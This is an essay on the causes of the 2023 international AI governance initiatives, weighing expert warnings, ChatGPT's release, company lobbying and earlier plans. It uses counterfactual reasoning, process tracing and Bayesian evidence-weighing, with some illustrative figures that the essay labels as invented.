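# Did Scientists' Warnings or ChatGPT Cause the International AI Initiatives of 2023?

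## The 2023 initiatives and the four explanations for them

Between May and November 2023, governments and the United Nations launched three international initiatives on artificial intelligence. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process, talks on generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound on request). The United Kingdom held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UN Secretary-General appointed an advisory body on the international governance of AI.

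All three came within a year of the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI to a mass public. They also came after an open letter in which scientists and technology executives asked for a pause in AI development, and two of the three came after a second, starker statement about human extinction. Some researchers and journalists have concluded that these warnings led the governments to start the initiatives. They may have, but ChatGPT might have had the same effect without them, AI companies were talking to the same governments in the same months, and officials had been working on AI policy for years.

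### What governments set up

The Hiroshima process began in part of one paragraph of a long communiqué issued on 20 May 2023, in which the G7 leaders (2023) told their ministers to form a working group on generative AI and hold its discussions by the end of the year. The group was to cooperate with the OECD, an economic policy organisation of mostly rich countries, and with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum that runs practical projects. The leaders' list of suggested topics included governance, copyright, transparency, foreign disinformation and responsible use, but not extinction or loss of control over AI. By 30 October the process had produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which the G7 leaders (2023) welcomed in a joint statement. A wider policy framework followed in December, according to *Hiroshima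 AI Process* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Bletchley had a narrower subject, "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met there on 1 and 2 November, according to the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK Government, 2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models, whether intended or not. They promised to cooperate and meet again, but took on no binding duties.

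The summit also produced a plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award (the highest prize in computing), to chair the group writing it. A smaller set of countries and companies agreed that new models should be tested for safety before and after release, as a minister told the House of Lords in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do some of that testing.

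António Guterres launched the UN body, a committee of experts, on 26 October in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, and asked for preliminary recommendations by the end of the year. These were to feed into talks on the Global Digital Compact, a proposed UN agreement on digital technology. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the UN chose the body's 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations, and the body delivered an interim and a final report.

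President Biden's executive order on AI, of 30 October 2023, was a national measure, but it fed into the other two initiatives that week. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reports that the G7 code had similar principles and that the British ambassador in Washington called the order's measures a contribution to a shared international agenda.

### ChatGPT and the two statements

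OpenAI, an American company with heavy investment from Microsoft, released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022. The program answers typed requests with essays, jokes, poems or advice. Fortune (2023) reported that it had a million users in as little as five days. The best-known estimate of its spread, from analysts at the bank UBS, is 100 million monthly users in January 2023. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported that about 13 million people a day visited that month, more than double the December level. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users, and Instagram took two and a half years.

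UBS was working from outside data, so the figure is rough, but later growth makes it easy to believe. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that around a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. The "ChatGPT shock" is the sudden public, commercial and political attention that followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

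The first of the two statements was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March and organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The signatories of this "pause letter" called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. They also asked for measures including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

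The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when it became news a week later, and eventually 31,810. Fortune (2023) highlighted Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two heads of AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, also signed.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit based in San Francisco, published the second statement on 30 May. Its single sentence ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text could open the discussion and show how many experts were worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed this "extinction statement". So did Sam Altman of OpenAI,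 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were among those building the most advanced systems. Meta's leaders had not signed at the time of the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The text was both a warning from scientists and a public position of the industry, so it is awkward evidence for separating the influence of the two.

"The warnings" usually means these texts and the public warnings that individual scientists, above all Hinton, gave that spring. The texts' demands match the initiatives only loosely. Neither text contains a request for a summit, and none of the three initiatives included a pause. The extinction statement comes closer to the initiatives, since the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said in the press release that reducing the risk would take global action and cited cooperation over nuclear weapons as a precedent.

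### Four explanations

The case for the warnings starts with the Bletchley summit. A week before it, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement word for word in a speech (UK Government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). The governments at the summit then wrote of catastrophic harm, and the scientist whom Britain picked to lead the report had signed both warnings. On this explanation, ministers who had treated AI as a matter of industrial policy acted because eminent people told them it might kill everyone. The speech is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Sunak had announced the summit in June, and the October quotation may be a justification found afterwards.

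The ChatGPT shock could have led governments to act without any letter. Ministers, their voters and their children could all use the product, and they could see its problems with copyright, cheating and false information without an expert's help. The G7 leaders said they were acting because generative AI was "increasingly prominent across countries and sectors". Japan's ministry likewise cites the technology's rapid development and spread in its account of the Hiroshima process. At the UN launch, Guterres spoke of a year of advances in chatbots, voice cloning and image generators, and expressly declined to go into "doomsday scenarios". The shock explains well why governments took up AI in 2023, but less well why one of them chose to hold a summit on the most extreme risks.

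Company lobbying might fill that gap. On this view, firms that expected regulation had an interest in shaping it early, preferably by steering it towards future systems and away from the products they were already selling. In the week of the Hiroshima summit, Altman told American lawmakers that regulation was essential, as RTÉ noted in its report on the G7 decision. Executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Sony sat on the UN body, according to Reuters' *United Nations creates advisory body to address AI governance* (2023). Some critics counted the extinction statement itself as lobbying, including the researcher Joanna Bryson, who called it "openly regulatory interference", as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts. Influence is harder to document than access, and a seat on a committee is little evidence of who wanted the committee. Sunak may also have pursued the companies for their investment,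 rather than being pursued by them.

Another explanation is that the initiatives came from plans already under way. The OECD had adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, the Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty, and EU lawmakers had been working on AI legislation for about five years. When the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) reported on the Hiroshima process in September, they described it as building on their own discussions of responsible AI in late April, before the leaders had met. The UN body was meant to contribute to negotiations on a wider digital agreement. On this account, much of what happened in 2023 continued existing plans, and ChatGPT or the warnings changed at most its timing and wording. This explanation fits Bletchley least well, because the British government called it the first summit of its kind.

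The three initiatives need not share one explanation. Judging by their founding documents, the Hiroshima process and the UN body look like responses to generative AI that officials fitted into existing channels, while Bletchley seems to reflect the warnings more. The explanations also overlap. The pause letter's signatories were reacting to GPT-4, so any effect the letter had was also partly due to the ChatGPT shock.

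### Reading causes from the sequence

Much of the case for the warnings rests on their having come first. A recent example is *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work, can be in a state's own interest. In its model, two rival states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of what it has built, which harms both states. The result depends heavily on how bad the states think losing control would be. If they are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once each state considers losing control about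 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

The formulas cannot show how high governments estimate the cost of losing control to be, so the paper looks for signs in recent history that their estimate is rising. It lists the pause letter, the extinction statement and some opinion polls, then the American executive order, the Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. It says that the expert warnings "triggered rapid political action" and that the move from alarm to institutions signals that the perceived cost of losing control is "a concrete driver of state policy".

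The paper supports its causal word, "triggered", only with the order of its list. It cites no minutes, drafts or testimony from anyone who took the decisions. It does not weigh ChatGPT or earlier plans as rival causes, and it omits the Hiroshima process, which the G7 leaders set up ten days before the extinction statement appeared. It is also doubtful that the executive order belongs on the list. Roussel and colleagues fairly present it as a safety measure that made developers share test results with the government, but ITPro Today described a White House more concerned with bias, lost jobs and national security than with losing control of AI. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which ran the pause letter, though that does not make them wrong. Their argument does not strictly need the letters to have caused anything. It would still hold if ChatGPT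 had frightened governments directly, but the lesson about warnings would not.

Journalists told the story in a similar order at the time. The ITPro Today article, published the day before the summit, opens with policymakers "in a state of panic" in June, after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the extinction statement, then turns to Sunak's announcement at the White House days later. Further down, it gives other explanations. Dragos Tudorache, a leading negotiator of the EU's AI law in the European Parliament, says Sunak began sounding the alarm in earnest only after the March letter, a different warning from the one in the opening. Observers attribute the summit to Britain's search for influence after Brexit and to the coming election. Joe White, the British technology envoy to the United States, says Sunak chose existential risk to avoid duplicating the work of the G7 and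 other forums. The article gives at least four causes in all, only one of them in the first three paragraphs, and offers no way to rank them.

The ranking matters because campaigners are still writing open letters. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it, over four times as many as signed the pause letter. Roussel and colleagues begin their paper with that call and use the events since 2023 to argue that its demand may be closer to feasible than critics assume. If the warnings of 2023 were enough to make governments act, another letter is an easy and promising way to make them act again. If governments were reacting to a product that a hundred million people had just started using, a letter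 without such a product behind it could change very little, however many people signed it. If the initiatives depended on the companies' consent, a letter asking for a ban on what they are trying to build is much less likely to work than a sentence their chief executives were willing to sign.

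## What it means to say a warning caused a summit, and how to test it

The claim that the warnings caused the Bletchley summit could mean that without them Britain would have held no summit, or would have held it a year later, on another subject or with other guests, or that the governments there would have agreed on a different text. These are five separate outcomes, and a warning can change one without changing the others. A prime minister who already wanted an international meeting on AI could have taken its subject from the extinction statement, which would then have influenced how the summit was framed but not whether it happened. An alarming letter might instead hurry a government into calling a meeting, and officials might then fill the agenda with copyright and disinformation.

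Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that explaining why an event happened also means explaining why it happened rather than something else. A historian can ask why interwar Germany became a fascist dictatorship rather than a liberal democracy like England, or rather than a traditional dictatorship like Austria, and may need different facts to answer each question. In the same way, the ChatGPT shock may explain why Britain held a summit on AI rather than none, but not why the summit was about catastrophic risk rather than jobs or copyright. If the warnings made a difference, they most likely did so by shaping the summit's focus.

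The five outcomes affect one another. A summit on the dangers of the most advanced models needs the few companies that build them, so changing the subject probably changes the guest list, and perhaps the final text.

### The probability of necessity

A counterfactual claim is a claim about what would have happened had a given cause been absent. One way to put a number on it is the probability of necessity, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did in fact occur. With W for the warnings and S for the summit:

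PN = P(no S if W had been absent | W and S both occurred)

The words after the bar restrict the question to a year that had both the warnings and the summit, as 2023 did. A doctor might similarly ask whether a smoker with cancer would have stayed healthy without smoking, which is different from asking how often smoking causes cancer.

Nobody can observe 2023 without the warnings, so the number has to come from things that people can observe. Under two assumptions it reduces to a simple formula:

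PN = [P(S | W) − P(S | no W)] / P(S | W)

Here P(S | W) is how often a summit follows in years with warnings, and P(S | no W) is how often one follows in years without them. If the figures were 60 per cent and 30 per cent, the probability of necessity would be (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6, or one half, so half of the summits in years with warnings would have taken place anyway.

One of the assumptions, exogeneity, is that nothing influences both the warnings and the summit. That is false here, since GPT-4 prompted the pause letter and could also have prompted the summit. The other, monotonicity, is that the warnings never prevent a summit that would otherwise have gone ahead. This is more plausible but not certain, because a demand for a six-month halt might deter a government that was trying to attract AI companies. Tian and Pearl show that without monotonicity, the formula gives only a lower limit.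 When the outcome has several levels, such as no meeting, a meeting of officials or a leaders' summit, monotonicity narrows the range but does not give a single figure, according to *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024).

The bigger problem is that estimating the frequencies requires many comparable years, some with warnings and some without, and we have only one year, 2023. Fearon describes this as a shortage of degrees of freedom, which he counts as the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. With one case and four explanations, the count is minus four. The only remedies are to add real cases, such as other countries or other technologies, or imaginary ones, such as the same year without the letters. Even with many comparable years, we would still need assumptions about how the causes work to infer from the frequencies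 what would have happened in a particular case.

### Why shares of credit need not add up

Suppose we knew the chance of a summit for each combination of the two main causes. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| What the year contains | Chance of a summit (invented) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT and the warnings | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT alone | 0.3 |
| The warnings alone | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

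Removing the warnings from a year with both causes lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.3, a drop of 0.3. Removing ChatGPT instead lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1, a drop of 0.5. The drops add up to 0.8, although the two causes together raised the chance by only 0.55, from 0.05 to 0.6.

This is correct. The warnings alone add 0.05 and ChatGPT alone adds 0.25. Together they add another 0.25, which counts towards both losses because removing either cause removes it. By the simple formula, the probabilities of necessity are 0.5 for the warnings and 0.83 for ChatGPT, which also sum to more than one. A statement like "the warnings deserve 40 per cent of the credit" therefore has no clear meaning unless the speaker gives a rule for dividing the joint part.

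To rank two causes, Fearon says, an analyst needs at least two imaginary cases, one with each cause present and the other absent. Those are the middle rows of the table. Comparing a quiet year with a year that had ChatGPT, warnings and a summit uses only the top and bottom rows, and can be badly misleading. If warnings only ever came in years that had a ChatGPT, an observer would see summits in 60 per cent of the years with warnings and 5 per cent of the others. The formula would then give the warnings a probability of necessity of 0.92 instead of 0.5, because the figure would include ChatGPT's effect.

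It helps to think of a cause as making an outcome more likely, not certain. Sekhon, a political scientist, illustrates this with a dispute over Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats contribute to social revolutions. Barbara Geddes's criticism of the claim succeeds if Skocpol meant that threats always have this effect, but Geddes's own data support Skocpol if she meant that threats make revolution more likely. Similarly, a government that ignored the warnings does not refute the view that they made action more likely elsewhere.

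The answer also depends on how much pure chance there was in the decision. The figure of 0.5 for the warnings rests on the assumption that the full details of the year, known and unknown, determined whether the summit would have happened without the warnings. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study outcomes that stay partly random even when every cause is in place, such as a decision that could have gone either way on the day. On their account, the fact that the summit happened is no guide to how chance would have fallen in a year without the warnings. If there are no hidden factors, only chance, the probability of necessity is the chance of no summit with ChatGPT alone, which is 0.7. The same frequencies can therefore give 0.5 or 0.7, depending on how political decisions are determined, which we cannot learn from archives. This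 is a good reason to distrust any precise figure for the influence of a letter.

Three further complications matter for 2023.

The warnings were partly a mediator, a step through which an earlier cause acts. ChatGPT and GPT-4 alarmed scientists, who published warnings that may have influenced ministers. Anyone imagining 2023 without ChatGPT must therefore decide which warnings would still have been published. In the example, removing ChatGPT lowers the figure by 0.5 if all of them would have been, and by 0.55 if none would. Warnings that ChatGPT prompted could still have helped cause the summit.

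Overdetermination occurs when several causes were each enough to produce the outcome. If we change the invented figures so that the chance of a summit is 0.6 with ChatGPT alone, with the warnings alone or with both, removing either cause leaves the chance unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 0.55. Adding the two separate losses gives zero, which could mislead a careless reader into concluding that neither cause mattered.

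Pre-emption occurs when one cause acts first and prevents another from taking effect. Suppose a prime minister reads the extinction statement on Monday and orders a summit. A company's chief executive had planned to propose one on Tuesday, and the prime minister would have agreed. The statement caused the summit in the ordinary sense, but a summit would have happened anyway. Under the counterfactual test, the statement therefore did not determine whether there was a summit, though it may have affected its date and subject. A historian asking who persuaded the prime minister and a campaigner deciding whether to write another statement would be right to give different answers about whether the statement caused the summit.

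### A shock and a ready-made problem

A well-known theory of how governments choose what to work on would lead us to expect something like the joint 0.25 in the table. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, developed the theory in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) from interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington.

Kingdon describes three streams that run largely independently of one another. The first is problems, meaning conditions that people have come to believe a government should do something about. The second is proposals, which specialists have been refining, often for years, before anybody powerful wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, public mood and changes of minister. Occasionally a crisis or a change of government opens a "policy window", a short period in which leaders are willing to act, and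 people whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs use it to attach their favourite proposal to a current problem. If nobody has a problem definition and a proposal ready, the window closes and little happens.

In 2023, the ChatGPT shock created an opportunity for governments to act on AI, and the warnings offered leaders a definition of the problem, which was that the most advanced systems might escape control and kill people on a huge scale. That definition would have stayed among specialists without the shock, and ministers without a definition would have had only a vague feeling that they ought to do something about AI. Because the initiatives needed both, the question of which one "really" caused them has no good answer.

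The theory supports a smaller role for the warnings than it first appears to, though. Copyright holders, trade unions, privacy regulators and researchers on bias had their own definitions of the problem, and any of these could have been taken up while the window was open. If so, the warnings were necessary for a summit about extreme risk but not for an international initiative. They would have been necessary for both only if no other definition called for a meeting of world leaders. The theory is also easy to fit to events afterwards, because an analyst can say that the window was open if a proposal succeeded and closed if it failed. It can guide research, but researchers still need evidence of what ministers were thinking and reading.

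### Four tests for a single event

Political scientists call this process tracing. The researcher predicts what traces each rival explanation should have left in dates, minutes, drafts or testimony, and then looks for them. *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (Van Evera, 1997) grades these predictions by two properties. A prediction is certain if the trace must be there when the explanation is true, and unique if no other explanation predicts it.

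A hoop test checks a prediction that must hold if an explanation is true but could also hold if it is false. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If he wasn't, he is innocent, but thousands of innocent people were in the state too. The claim that the pause letter led a government to hold a summit fails one hoop test, and is ruled out, if the government had already decided to hold the summit when the letter appeared. Passing this test adds very little support, because every decision taken after March 2023 passes it, including many that nobody would attribute to the letter.

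A smoking-gun test is the reverse, unique but not certain. A suspect found holding a smoking gun is almost surely guilty, but most murderers are never seen with one. An official note written before a summit was announced, recording that the minister wanted the summit because of the letter, would be evidence of this kind. The absence of such a note would prove little, since ministers often give their reasons aloud or not at all.

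Predictions that are both certain and unique make a doubly decisive test. Bank camera footage of the robbers' faces is one example. A complete record of a decision, with every option and the reasons for and against it, might come close, but few governments keep one and fewer publish it. The weakest test, with neither property, is a straw in the wind, such as a signatory's dinner with an adviser in the right month. Van Evera admits that most of the predictions political scientists work with are straws in the wind.

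People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about which test it belongs to. Some historians blame the Spanish-American War of 1898 on a plot by American leaders to seize the Philippines. Others reply that the leaders' diaries and private letters don't mention a plot. The critics consider this a failed hoop test, but believers answer that good conspirators leave no records, which would make it only a straw-in-the-wind test. Anyone who finds no mention of the pause letter in the records of 2023 will face the same argument. The answer depends on how often ministers influenced by a letter leave a written record of it, and a researcher should settle that before looking.

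People also disagree about whether a piece of evidence is unique to one explanation. In December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II talked of war at a meeting with his military leaders, and some historians have taken this as proof that Germany planned the First World War. Critics answer that the Kaiser often said violent things he did not mean. The same problem arises when a leader quotes a warning about extinction, because leaders often quote things for effect.

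*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) illustrates the tests with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer has been killed. The trainer had a surgical knife with him. If it is extraordinary for a trainer to carry such a knife, it is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant to injure the horse. If it is merely odd, it is a straw. Holmes rules out two human suspects because they fail hoop tests, and concludes from several straws that the horse killed the trainer.

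Elimination works in the trainer's case because there was only one killer. That assumption fails for 2023, because ChatGPT, the warnings, the companies and the older plans could all have contributed, so ruling out one does not show that another was a cause. Collier accepts this criticism in a 2019 addendum, citing later work by Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that can be true together. Strong evidence of lobbying before Bletchley therefore does not refute the claim that the warnings contributed, unless it also shows that the lobbying was enough without them.

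### Weighing evidence with odds

The four tests are landmarks on a continuous scale. Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, notes that they draw informally on Bayesian logic, the mathematics of revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Tasha Fairfield, a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, made the link explicit. The rule at the centre of Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, is:

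posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more believable one explanation is than its rival before the researcher considers the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if that explanation is true than if its rival is. To judge this ratio, the researcher assumes the first explanation is true and asks how surprising the evidence would be, then does the same for the rival.

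Either the prime minister would not have held a summit on extreme risks without the warnings, or he would have held it anyway once ChatGPT had made AI a matter for leaders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that the warnings were necessary start at one to two, a probability of 33 per cent. The prime minister then quotes the extinction statement in a speech. If the warnings were necessary, such a quotation is quite likely, say 0.6. If they were not, it is less likely but not surprising, say 0.3, because a leader who had chosen the subject for other reasons would still be glad of famous scientists' support. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, so the odds double to even and the probability rises to 50 per cent. The quotation is therefore evidence that the warnings were necessary, but it leaves the question open.

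The evidence in a smoking-gun test might be a private minute, written before the announcement, in which an official records that the prime minister wants the summit because of the warnings. Few such conversations reach paper, so we assign the minute a probability of only 0.1 if the warnings were necessary, and 0.001 if they were not. Finding it would multiply the odds that the warnings were necessary by 100, to fifty to one, and raise the probability from 33 to 98 per cent. The minute is strong evidence, despite being unlikely under both explanations, because it is so much less likely under the rival one. If a full search found no such minute, the odds would be multiplied by 0.9 / 0.999, and the probability would fall from 33 to 31 per cent.

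The hoop test is whether the decision came after the warnings, as it must have if they were necessary. Suppose there was a 0.8 chance that it would have come after them even if they were not necessary. Passing the test then raises the probability that the warnings were necessary from 33 to 38 per cent, while failing it reduces that probability to zero.

Fairfield and Charman think the named tests are unnecessary because everything lies on one scale. They prefer to measure evidence in decibels, by analogy with sound, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, roughly the smallest change in loudness that people notice. They suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of a thousand, for decisive evidence. They point out that the ratio in Bennett's numerical example of a smoking gun was only 4, or 6 decibels, which is worth noticing but not decisive.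 The imaginary minute, at 20 decibels, would also fall short of their standard.

The weight of a piece of evidence also depends on which rival explanation it is tested against. Fairfield had studied why Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy for the rich in 2005. She argued that it did so because the president, during an election campaign about inequality, had publicly challenged it to support the change. Informants in the governing coalition told her that the coalition had considered ending the subsidy in several earlier reforms and dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman give this testimony 30 decibels against the theory that Chile's institutions encourage consensus, because the same institutions had produced no consensus before. They give it 3 decibels against the theory that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by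 2005.

A prime minister's quotation of the extinction statement is similar evidence. It counts heavily against the idea that his summit merely continued older plans for trustworthy AI, because those plans hardly needed a sentence about extinction. It counts very little against the idea that he wanted prestige and found the sentence useful. An argument for the warnings can look much stronger than it is when it rules out only the weakest alternative explanation.

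### Why ten quotations are not ten pieces of evidence

Suppose the prime minister and his ministers quote the extinction statement ten times. Multiplying ten likelihood ratios of 2 gives 1,024, which would raise the odds in favour of the warnings from 1:2 to 512:1, absurdly close to certainty.

The error is treating the quotations as independent. Each piece of evidence should be judged given the explanation and the evidence already counted. If one office writes all the speeches and keeps the sentence among its approved lines, the later quotations are likely whatever the reason for the summit. Once the first has appeared, the chance of another might be 0.9 under either explanation. The ratio for each of the remaining nine is then 1, so the odds remain even, as they were after the first quotation.

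Fairfield and Charman faced this problem in the Chilean case, where a finance ministry official and the former president both attributed the reform to the public challenge. They counted the two statements as one piece of evidence, worth 10 decibels, because the two men's circles would have talked to each other and shared an analysis whichever explanation was true. They also advise researchers to treat testimony as evidence that a certain person said something, rather than as the fact that it is true. A speech directly shows that a leader chose to give a reason in public, and the researcher still has to find out whether it was his actual reason.

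In the same way, newspapers can make one piece of evidence look like several. Ten articles that trace a summit to the extinction statement may all rely on one briefing, or on each other. The same account from an official of another government who had no part in the briefing would add more evidence than an eleventh article.

### The objection that the numbers are made up

One objection to this method is that the priors and likelihoods are the researcher's own estimates. If the researcher gives a quotation a 0.3 chance of appearing without the warnings, the likelihood ratio is 2. An estimate of 0.5 would reduce the ratio to 1.2, making the quotation nearly worthless as evidence, and an estimate of 0.1 would increase it to 6. A researcher who wants the warnings to have mattered can choose numbers that favor that conclusion and present a hunch as a calculation.

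Fairfield and Charman concede much of this, writing that the probabilities in such work cannot be set unambiguously and that using numbers may hide vagueness behind false precision. The danger is worst when pieces of evidence conflict, because small changes in the numbers can then reverse the conclusion. The method also takes a lot of work. Their analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that case and three others.

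They reply that a researcher can report only the likelihood ratios and leave the priors to the reader, or try several priors and check whether the conclusion holds. With the invented figures, a sceptic who starts at odds of ten to one against the warnings ends at 17 per cent after the quotation, and a reader who starts at even odds ends at 67 per cent. If they saw the private minute instead, they would end at 91 and 99 per cent, so only the minute brings the two readers close together.

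Another part of the reply is that explicit numbers show where people disagree. Two people arguing about whether the warnings caused Bletchley may find that they differ only on how often politicians quote scientists for effect, which they could then study. *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference*, a later book by Fairfield and Charman (2022), compares the researcher to a detective who uses news archives, historical records and interviews to find the best explanation. In *A Seminal Achievement*, Bennett (2022) welcomed the book as the first comprehensive approach to formal Bayesian process tracing.

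The reply does not make the numbers objective, but it does make a good case for using the ratios as a discipline, because they require the researcher to ask how likely each minute, speech or date would have been anyway. The evidence on the events of 2023 can support little more than rough ratios, so a final probability to two decimal places would be falsely precise.

### What makes a counterfactual credible

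Process tracing can show that a letter persuaded a minister to act, but it cannot by itself show that there would have been no summit without the letter. Someone else, such as a company executive due to meet the minister a few days later, might have had the same effect, and that possibility may have left no evidence. Ruling it out requires an argument about what would have happened without the letter. Historians tend to distrust such arguments because they suspect that people invent whatever alternative past suits them.

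Fearon requires the imagined change to be "cotenable" with everything else the argument relies on, meaning that those other facts could still have held if the cause had been absent. His example is the First World War, which some scholars blame on a widespread belief that whoever attacked first would win. They argue that without this "cult of the offensive" the July crisis of 1914 would have passed. But removing the belief would have changed other conditions too. Scott Sagan objected that purely defensive armies could not have credibly promised to help their allies, which might have invited other wars.

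Imagining 2023 without ChatGPT raises the same difficulty. The pause letter's signatories asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so that letter could not have existed without OpenAI's new models. Filling in the table's row for warnings alone means imagining different warnings about older systems, which might have persuaded fewer people. Removing the extinction statement is much easier. The Center for AI Safety might have dropped the idea after failing to recruit enough well-known signatories, and ChatGPT, the G7 and the British government would have been unchanged. Fearon expects cotenability to be easier to satisfy for small causes, such as a particular decision, than for large ones, such as nationalism.

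Later writers have added to the list. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, recommends small, easily imaginable changes to the real world, predictions over a short period, and generalisations supported by evidence. Any further changes the story needs should be consistent with one another. The analyst should also compare the story with competing ones and consider whether people would have acted to return history to its original course. Short stretches of history are preferable because each uncertain step lowers the probability of the whole chain. If it takes five steps to get from the absence of a letter to the absence of an institute, and each has a probability of 0.8, the whole chain has a probability of only 0.33.

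Levy also warns that people who know how something turned out tend to think it was always likely. Even events that once seemed very improbable, like the end of the Cold War, can come to look overdetermined. People who now feel that governments were bound to hold an AI summit in 2023 can test that feeling by asking whether they would have predicted one in the autumn of 2022. Hindsight favours ChatGPT and the older plans over the warnings as explanations, because large forces make an outcome look more inevitable than a single letter does.

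The opposite danger is making too much of one document, since not every necessary condition is a cause worth naming. Fearon recalls Pascal's remark that history would have been different had Cleopatra's nose been shorter, and asks whether her nose therefore caused the First World War. He answers that a cause should make the outcome substantially more likely than the many other things that could have happened, which her nose did not. Similarly, the invention of the computer was necessary for the Bletchley summit but made it no more likely than countless other meetings. The extinction statement has a better claim to be a cause because it was about the summit's subject.

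Of these requirements, allowing for people's reactions most weakens the case that the warnings mattered. Had the statement never appeared, Hinton and Bengio would still have been alarmed, the heads of the AI companies would still have had access to ministers, and the pause letter would still have been public. Some of these people would probably have found another way to say the same thing. So removing one particular document, which is the easiest counterfactual to defend, may have changed rather little. Events would probably have differed more if ChatGPT had appeared and no eminent scientist had voiced alarm, but it is much harder to imagine how that could have happened.

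## What the order of events rules out

A cause must come before its effect, and this is the easiest hoop test to apply to the warnings because most of the dates are public. The extinction statement passes, since it was published eight days before Britain announced its summit on 7 June 2023. On the day of the announcement, Sanchez Graells (2023) cited the statement in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* and wrote that recent claims of an existential threat from AI "seem to have jolted" Rishi Sunak into action.

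Announcement dates can be misleading, though. A warning can only have caused a decision that came after it, and governments seldom announce a decision on the day they make it. Officials first draft documents, consult allies and wait for a suitable occasion. A warning published in the meantime cannot have caused the decision, but it will look like a cause if officials quote it in the announcement.

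The table below therefore lists the main events and what each date records. Most dates come from government releases and communiqués, and the rest from the press.

| Date | Event | What the date records |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Release |
| 13 March 2023 | Britain announces an AI taskforce in a foreign policy review | Announcement of an earlier decision |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Release |
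| 22 March | Date on the pause letter, which makes the news on 29 March | Publication |
| 29 March | British white paper on AI regulation | Publication after long drafting |
| Mid-April | Drafts for the G7 digital ministers mention consistent AI rules | Work in progress |
| By 20 April | Japan's prime minister confirms that G7 leaders will discuss ChatGPT | Announcement |
| 24 April | Britain gives its taskforce £100 million | Announcement |
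| 29–30 April | G7 digital ministers meet in Takasaki | Decision, published at once |
| 1 May | News that Geoffrey Hinton has left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers | Publication |
| 15 May | Japan's prime minister says he wants a "Hiroshima AI Process" | Announcement before the formal decision |
| 18 May | Press reports Sunak's call for "guardrails" | Public remark |
| 20 May | G7 leaders create the Hiroshima process | Formal decision, published at once |
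| 24 May | Sunak and three AI company heads issue a statement naming "existential threats" | Meeting, with same-day publication |
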